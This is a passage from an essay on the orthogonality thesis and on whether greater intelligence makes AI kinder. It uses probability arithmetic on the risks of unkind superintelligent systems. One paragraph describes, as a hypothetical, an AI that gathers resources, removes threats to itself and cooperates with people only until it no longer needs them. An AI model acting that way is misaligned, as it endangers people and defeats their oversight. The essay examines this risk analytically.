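Aaronson was arguing about what is likely, while Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. Aaronson grants that the paperclip-maker is possible, so he accepts the thesis he seems to reject. A common reply is therefore that he has mistaken what the thesis claims, but this is only partly fair, because proving that something is possible doesn't settle how likely it is.

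The more fundamental reply is that education improves people's goals only when they already have some concern for others. A child who learns that stealing makes the victim miserable may stop stealing, because the child already cared a little. A psychopath given the same education may just learn whom it is most profitable to rob. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that some people grow kinder as they learn and reflect, but they regard this as a fact about humans, not a law that applies to all minds. If they are right, Aaronson's evidence supports a tendency among humans, and we need a further reason to expect it in machines.

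*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* suggests some reasons. Most developers want their systems to be compatible with human life, and motives that make them so may be about as easy to instill as any others. Or it may be very hard for a system to predict how people behave in groups without acquiring some real sense of social responsibility. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, similarly suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. If so, engineers couldn't easily remove a system's moral sensitivity without damaging the rest of its intelligence.

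These explanations are only possibilities. If developers' intentions explain the link between intelligence and kindness, it will hold only while developers have good intentions and the skill to carry them out. If Railton is right, the link might hold even in an AI built by a careless developer. But Dung notes that Railton's view would make a moral superintelligence likely, not certain, and an AI may be sensitive to moral considerations without caring about them.

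### When is a tendency not enough?

A tendency is a good basis for many decisions. A bank that lends to thousands of people can rely on most of them to repay, because each default costs it little and it can raise its interest rate to cover the losses. A tendency is much less useful when a single failure would be a disaster.

Suppose that companies build 100 AI systems, that each is kind with probability 99%, and that the systems are independent of one another. The chance that all of them are kind is

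0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If each of 100 highly intelligent minds independently has a 99% chance of being kind, there is a 63% chance that at least one is unkind. For a 99% chance that all 100 are kind, each would need about a 99.99% chance of being kind.

Real systems wouldn't be fully independent, because companies copy one another's methods. If all 100 shared the same character, the chance that they are all kind would go back up to 99%, but there would be a 1% chance that they are all unkind. Among independent systems, the kind ones might restrain an unkind one, provided that no system is much more powerful than the others, but if all the systems were unkind, there would be no kind ones to restrain them.

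Greater intelligence also changes how much is at stake. With a known correlation of 0.1, a mind of average intelligence has a 50% chance of being less kind than the average person, and a mind 10 SDs above average has a 16% chance. Count every such mind as unkind, and suppose that the more intelligent one could do a thousand times as much harm. Expected harm is the chance of harm multiplied by its size, so it changes by a factor of

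(0.16 × 1,000) / (0.50 × 1) = 320

The more intelligent mind is more likely to be kind, but its expected harm is 320 times that of the less intelligent one. To keep expected harm from rising, its chance of being unkind would have to fall to one in 2,000.

Counting everyone below average as unkind is harsh. If only minds more than 2 SDs below average count, the chance of being unkind falls much more steeply, from about 2.3% to 0.13%, but expected harm still rises about 56 times. If the slope is as uncertain as the most favourable compassion results suggest, the chance of below-average compassion does not fall below 16% at any level of intelligence. Any increase in power of more than about threefold would then outweigh the improvement in character.

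An unkind mind can do this sort of harm without hating anyone. Bostrom argues that almost any final goal gives a mind reasons to gather resources and remove threats to itself. Even an AI that only wanted to calculate the digits of pi could use more computers, and it might cooperate with people until it no longer needed them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) notes that skill at means-ends reasoning guarantees neither an aversion to power nor concern for human welfare. It concludes only that, before deploying an AI agent, nobody should be extremely confident that it won't seek power.

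### Deciding without a guarantee

Demanding a guarantee before doing anything would be unreasonable. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that people know hardly anything with certainty but still rely on a great deal, including other people's habits. Parents, for example, leave their children with babysitters who are only very probably kind. A tendency that raises the chance of kindness from 50% to 84% is therefore well worth knowing about.

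The harm calculation also leaves out the good a kind mind could do. Suppose a kind mind with a thousand times the power does 1,000 units of good and an unkind one does 1,000 units of harm. With an 84% chance of kindness, the expected result is 840 − 160 = 680 units of good, while a mind of average intelligence and power would on average do as much harm as good. Someone who cared only about the expected result would build the more intelligent mind, unless the possible harm was more than about five times the possible good.

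Human extinction might well be that much larger. It is also permanent, so nobody could learn from the mistake. Developers could also delay building the mind while they try to make kindness more likely. If they could raise the chance of kindness from 84% to 99%, the expected result would rise from 680 to 980 units, so it would be worth giving up as much as 300 units to do so.

Aaronson and Häggström both reason with probabilities rather than rely on a guarantee. In 2023, Aaronson estimated about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and at least as high a chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity. He favoured going ahead with extreme caution. In 2021, Häggström estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at around 10%.

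Häggström also shows how to account for uncertainty about the argument from moral truth. Suppose the argument has a 30% chance of being right, that it would protect us completely if it were, and that the risk of catastrophe would otherwise be 20%. The overall risk is then 0.7 × 20% = 14%. This is lower than 20%, but still a very high risk of catastrophe.

Engineers rarely have guarantees either, and they demand smaller chances of failure where failure would do more harm. Aviation regulators ask airliner designers to show that each kind of failure that would bring down the aircraft should happen less than about once in a billion flying hours. Designers can show this because they can test the parts, install backups and study past accidents. Nobody can yet make a similarly precise estimate of the chance that a superintelligence would be unkind.

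A tendency towards kindness makes precautions less valuable if the stakes stay the same. A precaution that halves the chance of an unkind mind removes 25 percentage points of risk when that chance is 50%, but only 8 points when it is 16%. But if the mind with the 16% chance is more intelligent and could do a thousand times as much harm, the precaution prevents 320 times as much expected harm as in the 50% case.
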